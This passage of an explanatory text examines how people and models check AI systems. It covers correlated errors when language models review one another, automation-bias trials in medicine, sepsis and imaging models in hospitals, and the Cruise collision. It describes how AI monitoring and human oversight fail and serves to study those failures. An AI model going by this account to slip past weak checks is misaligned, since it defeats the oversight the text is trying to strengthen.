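For any dose between 3.9 and 4.1, the first term lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second is zero, so the score is always positive. This proves the result for every dose in that range without testing any of them. Between 2.5 and 3.5, the second term may or may not be zero, so the proof must handle the two cases separately. A network with 1,000 such undecided units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Verification tools eliminate most of these by calculating bounds, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

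The verification tools of 2025 and 2026 can prove properties of small control networks over wide ranges of inputs. Researchers have proved several properties of a standard test case, an experimental collision-avoidance network for aircraft with five inputs and 300 internal units. For image classifiers with millions of parameters, the tools can sometimes prove that no tiny change to one particular picture will alter its label. Large language models remain far beyond these tools for almost any property that matters to safety.

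Faster computers will extend these limits, but engineers will still lack the specification they need for a proof. To prove that a detector recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define mathematically which grids of pixels contain one, and engineers who could do that would have little need to train a network. Pai argues more formally that the true relation between inputs and correct outputs is usually unknown, so engineers can only set a limit that a model's error will probably not exceed.

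### Three versions and a vote

Engineers have long used redundancy to build reliable machines from less reliable parts. An identical backup does not protect against a software fault, as Ariane 5 and the UK flight plan program showed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams therefore each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

Butler and Finelli calculated what redundancy could achieve. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and the system fails when two fail together. If the failures are independent, each pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶. There are three pairs, so the system fails about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about 1 chance in 100 million per hour. Engineers could test each version individually in a few weeks. If the failures are not independent, the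 hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were good, failing on average on 7 of every 10,000 inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 170 at most if failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

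Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment had not followed the full development method, which was meant to prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, on which published reliability calculations depended, and had not claimed that the technique was worthless. The objections are a fair reason not to apply the experiment's numbers to a professional project. They do less to support the independence assumption, because other researchers' experiments also found more shared failures than it predicts.

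Butler and Finelli argued that the experiment worked only because the versions failed often enough to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low. Such experiments therefore cannot establish independence for extremely reliable programs, even though they can refute it for ordinary ones.

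### Two checkers that each miss 1 percent

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a hospital uses two programs to check drug orders for mistakes, and each misses 1 percent of them. If their misses are independent, one mistake in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) gets past both.

Now suppose that 98 percent of mistakes are easy and neither checker ever misses them. The other 2 percent are hard, perhaps doses that are normal for most patients but wrong for someone with failing kidneys, and each checker misses half of these. Each checker still misses 1 percent of all mistakes, but both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent, or 50 in 10,000. The second checker halves the number of missed mistakes instead of cutting it by 99 percent.

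Nothing in this example connects the two checkers, which could have different makers and different training data. In general, if the chance of missing a mistake varies from one mistake to another, and both checkers find the same ones hard:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

Here that is 0.0001 + 0.0049 = 0.005. The variance is zero only if all mistakes are equally hard, which is almost never true.

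The same reasoning suggests choosing a second checker that easily catches the mistakes the first finds hard, because the pair can then do better than independence predicts. A written rule that looks up each patient's kidney function might catch the orders that a classifier misses, while a second classifier trained on similar orders probably would not. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability over a single one. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is the wrong way to calculate that gain, because it assumes that they fail independently.

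### Language models that check one another

Developers now often ask one language model to check another's work, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models that shared a company or architecture, and also between larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

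That last result makes it harder to choose a strong checker, since the most accurate models available may also be the most alike. But the hospital can't use the 60 percent figure directly in its calculation, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. The hospital needs to know how often the second checker misses a mistake that the first has already missed, which was 1 percent in the independent example and 50 percent in the correlated one. Benchmark questions may also be harder or easier than drug orders.

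The hospital would have to measure the joint miss rate itself by inserting known mistakes into a test set and running both checkers on them. To support a claim that fewer than one mistake in 10,000 gets past both, it would need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 mistakes with no joint misses. To confirm only that the joint rate was below 1 percent, 300 would be enough. The mistakes would have to resemble the ones staff make, including the hard ones, and the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever either supplier changed its model.

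## Experiments on how well people supervise automated advice

A hospital can also use a person as the second checker. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own often adopt it, errors included, even though a person might seem less likely than another model to repeat the first model's mistakes. Experimenters measure how often this happens by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

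### The tasks that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people the tasks they do worst. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and operators get the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, as well as knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm must act on much less information.

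A computer's decisions are also hard to check if a company installed it because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has little basis for overruling it and no time to follow its reasoning. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators so little practice. She was writing about industrial plants and relied on other people's studies, so her paper does not show how large these effects are.

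Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They distinguished *automation complacency*, in which people check a machine too little because other tasks compete for their attention, from *automation bias*, in which people tend to accept a system's output, or the lack of any output, instead of checking for themselves. Automation bias leads to *omission errors*, when people miss a problem the system did not report, and *commission errors*, when they follow its wrong advice.

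Most of the experiments were laboratory simulations. In a typical study of complacency, participants steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel tanks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. In studies of automation bias, participants flew a simulated aircraft or ran a simulated plant with an imperfect decision aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that students with such an aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97 percent of them.

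Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The percentages come from simulations, so they are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the physicians. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according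 to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed set; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed set. If the three sound recommendations in the flawed set worked as well as they did in the other group, accuracy on the other three cases would have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 62 percent.

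The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice misleading the second. But other research suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

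### Cancers the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did measure how people performed alone. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose images it wrongly marked.

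On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. For a typical reader, that is a drop from about ten cancers caught to five or six. The added misses are omission errors, since the AI gave no wrong instruction but left the cancers unmarked.

For the 14 healthy women, the readers' rate of correct clearances rose from 21 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it, even though the AI had marked something in every case. The marks carried suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. But readers would also clear more healthy women and miss more cancers if they had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. All ten used the AI in that round, so the study cannot fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of repeating the test.

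Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, considers this reduction the reason they missed the cancers. A 6 percent reduction seems too small to explain most of the loss in detection, and readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Sources differ on which cases had shorter gazes. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them on mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them on the missed cancers.

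Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
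|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong category in more than half the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Some of those mistakes might not matter to a patient, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up. The study also had no unaided readings for comparison.

### Seconds to take back control

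A driver taking over from an automated car has much less time than a radiologist. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator at 70 mph. The simulator prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. Drivers with no other task took a median of 4.6 seconds, with a range of about 2 to 26. Drivers who were reading took a median of 6.1 seconds, in which the car would travel about 190 metres.

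A review of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. But a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation, so a short takeover time does not guarantee a good response. Designers also have to allow for the slowest drivers. The drivers in these studies were clearly asked to take over, whereas the operator in Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

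### Training, explanations and displayed confidence

In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. Every participant took the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis either with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 percent confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

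The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues do not support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the short answer. The benefit of the reasoning must have come mainly from something other than correcting errors. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a short answer, and the reasoning may also have persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. The ranked list had the worst effect. Radiologists followed its first suggestion 80 percent of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, perhaps because a list of alternatives made it seem that someone had already considered them.

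A smaller study found a larger benefit from heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. Pesapane's team shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them.

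The experiment may have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. The researchers had altered the recommendations, but the heatmaps presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis, so the two may have visibly disagreed. When a model makes a real error, by contrast, its heatmap will probably highlight the features that led to the error. The radiologists also always saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same images twice.

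The same study casts doubt on a popular safeguard. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they open the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. But participants who did so still changed a correct first reading to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9 percent of the altered cases, hardly better than the 36.1 percent without this step. A written first opinion may still be useful, because it lets a department check afterwards how often the AI changed people's minds and whether the AI was right.

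Displaying confidence helped in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who each evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

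The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families, so it gave physicians new information about each recommendation as well as a reminder to be careful. It would help less if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could mislead physicians further. Errors that researchers insert deliberately may also be easier for other models to detect than ChatGPT's own errors. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it does not show whether either would work alone.

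Another approach is to make people compare alternatives. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one design that presented evidence for and against each diagnosis and another that showed clinicians similar past cases. Both improved accuracy, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

### Shared reading in the MASAI trial

These experiments also contain evidence that supervision works. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment rejected about 70 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning. Without supervision, all of those diagnoses would have stood. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that measured patient outcomes in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every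 mammogram, or screening with AI support.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026).

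Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12 percent reduction. But with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than two readers, and it did. The evidence for an improvement in sensitivity is stronger. Epocrates reports sensitivity of 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more cancers detected.

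In MASAI, the AI gave each examination a risk score, and a radiologist read every examination, including those with low scores. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Every case therefore had at least one radiologist looking for cancer rather than waiting for a warning, and second readings went to the women most likely to benefit.

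Automation bias could still have occurred in MASAI. A cancer that the AI scored as low-risk had only one reader, and the low score might have reassured that reader. But the trial's results include any cancers missed for this reason, and the whole arrangement still performed at least as well as two readers. This is compatible with the results of Taib's study, which measured what happens when the AI misses a cancer, using a test set in which it missed 14 of 40, whereas MASAI measured the overall effect at the AI's actual miss rate.

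The trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. It does not show that a clinic with less experienced radiologists would get the same results, or that removing the remaining reader would be safe.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

People who work well with AI may still get worse at working without it. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 percent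 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors were experienced, and a fall of this size would matter to patients. Skill loss is a plausible explanation, and Bainbridge had predicted it for plant operators. Doctors used to on-screen prompts may also search less actively without them.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. In the later period, the detection rate in the 734 colonoscopies that used AI was 25.3 percent, which is below the earlier rate without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. This might mean that the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could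 replace, but heavier workloads or healthier patients would also lower the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

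### Ten thousand cases

A reviewer's attention can make a large difference to how many errors get through, whether the cases are drug orders, scans or changes to AI-written code. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 2 percent, or 200, wrong. An alert reviewer who catches 90 percent of these errors misses 20. If the same reviewer comes to rely on the model and catches only 50 percent, 100 get through, five times as many.

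A more accurate model can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. If engineers halve the model's error rate to 1 percent, but the reviewer trusts it more and now catches only half of its errors, 50 errors get through instead of the original 20. The model's error rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent to bring that number back to 20.

Reviewers also introduce errors by overruling correct answers. Suppose an alert reviewer wrongly changes 1 percent of the 9,800 correct answers and a relaxed one changes 0.1 percent (both figures are invented):

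| Reviewer | Model's errors missed | Correct answers wrongly changed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Alert | 20 | 98 | 118 |
| Relying on the model | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The two reviewers make nearly the same number of errors, but of different kinds. If a missed error kills a patient and a wrong change only causes an extra test, the alert reviewer is far better. If both do equal harm, the extra vigilance doesn't help. A hospital therefore needs to measure both kinds of mistake before deciding how sceptical its reviewers should be.

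### Oversight as a legal requirement

Many laws require human oversight but don't require anyone to make these measurements. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

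Green proposed that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review that case and reject it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

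These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism, because an official who signs off on results she cannot understand or overrule would not meet its requirements. But the experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias offers limited protection, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when the advice was wrong. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

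In the example of 10,000 cases, even the relaxed reviewer halves the number of model errors that get through, which is a reason to keep the requirement. Green objects that an unsupervised model may be the wrong comparison. If regulators would have refused to approve the model without a reviewer, the requirement allowed it into use, and the 100 missed errors should be compared with the errors people made before they had the model. MASAI made that comparison and the AI-supported arrangement did well, but few other systems have evidence of this quality.

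A hospital could test how well its nurses catch its dose classifier's mistakes by inserting some deliberately, as it would to test a second model. It could hide 200 wrong doses labelled "correct" among several months of real orders, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. If nurses caught half, the hospital would know their true catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. The inserted mistakes would have to be rare because, as Bainbridge warned, operators who see too many artificial failures stop trusting the system.

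## Learned systems observed in hospitals and on roads

A hospital that plants 200 wrong doses in a test knows where they are, but once a model is in ordinary use, someone has to identify its errors later from patients' records or camera footage. Two of the best-documented cases are driverless taxis and a sepsis warning used across American hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic records used by more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

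*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

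Unlike sensitivity, the *area under the curve* (AUC) does not depend on where a hospital sets the alarm. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and timed the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, so it had trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when.

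Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of the cases, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is a benefit if staff would have acted on the alerts, though they would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

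A later study suggested that the model was partly following the doctors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
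| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment, such as a blood culture | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture or antibiotics, the model's score can rise once those orders enter the record. The alert is then correct but gives the doctor no new information. Part of the fall may also occur because the model has fewer measurements early in a stay. But a nurse who needs a warning before anyone suspects sepsis has the same few measurements, so the last row is the relevant one for her.

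### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site. It still raised so many false alarms that, with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The figures leave out patients who had sepsis in their first hour but no blood count, because Epic does not consider the scores reliable without one. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases.

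The way researchers count affects results for the new version as much as for the old one. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first used only the highest score from each stay, as most studies do, and got an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, they got an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses see alerts as they arrive and cannot wait to learn which score was the highest.

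Those hospitals used the untuned version, which probably explains some of the low figure. On an hourly measure, the tuned versions in the four-system study still had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. A common remedy for too many alerts is to silence repeats for eight hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silenced the later, useful one in a patient who did develop sepsis. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule along with the model.

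In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Patients who change

A model can do worse in service than in testing for several reasons. The most familiar is distribution shift, which affected the sepsis model both between places and over time. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan would have had to set the new version's alarm threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or get more alerts than its staff could handle.

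The shift over time came with COVID-19, when the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent in about six weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the model's first version before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to about 14 percent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise came from an increase in alerts, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

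The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly reflected how ill these patients were. But hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis, and a correct warning can still prompt the wrong treatment if a new illness triggered it.

### Shortcuts, proxies and ties

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no lasting connection to it. The National Academies committee mentions a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a medical case using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A neural network could identify an image's source more than 99.9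 percent of the time, and a model that used only the source to predict pneumonia would have had an AUC of 0.86.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.82 on images from a third hospital, in Indiana. The network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicted pneumonia at the first two hospitals but was not a sign of the disease. The usual test, on new images from the same hospitals, could not have exposed this because those images contained the same cue. The Indiana test did expose it, though other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the drop.

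A model can also fail by accurately predicting the wrong quantity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the model to predict medical costs, a *proxy* for illness that insurers record well. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the cutoff score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

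The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the disparity. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the scores with patients' health. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 18 to 47 percent. Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of target hid it.

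Many different models usually fit the same training data equally well, and chance decides which one the engineers get. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described this problem, called *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers on identical data with identical code, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, all were right about 76 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

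The fall in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread is a new problem because the standard test gave no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another. A hospital that retrains its dose classifier every month could get the same test score each time but a different error rate for patients with failing kidneys. To detect the change, it would have to test each new version on those patients separately.

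### How many hospitals look

Regular checks could catch some of these problems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Some of the variation may be chance, but a hospital that tested the model only once could have done so when its AUC was above average and overestimated its usual performance.

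In a federal survey, 71 percent of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office. Of these, 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 79 percent had evaluated or monitored some after installation, Healthcare Dive reported. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that only 66 percent had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, and 53 percent had monitored most or all of them after installation. About a third of the hospitals that used such models neither checked most of them for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them in use.

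These answers are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. Hospitals that monitor their models may have been more likely to respond. The survey also did not establish what counted as monitoring, which could be anything from comparing a model's output with patients' outcomes every month to glancing at the number of alerts.

### Cruise and the pull-over manoeuvre

A driverless car's mistakes should be easier to notice because the car can hit someone. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

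Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and both published their findings in January 2024. The car had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, a sensible response to a scrape with another car. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at the wrong speed, which the software classified as a mechanical fault. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

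As in the fatal crash in Tempe, a written rule acted on a wrong classification and made the harm much worse. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving alone was unlikely to reveal the fault.

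In meetings with regulators the day after the collision, Cruise staff tried to show the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees already knew of it. Cruise also omitted it from a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

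The case also shows that outsiders may lack the evidence to understand a failure. A bystander could see the taxi hit a woman, but only Cruise had the records needed to explain why it moved again. A regulator who read only the written report would have counted the event as an ordinary collision.

### Waymo and the school buses

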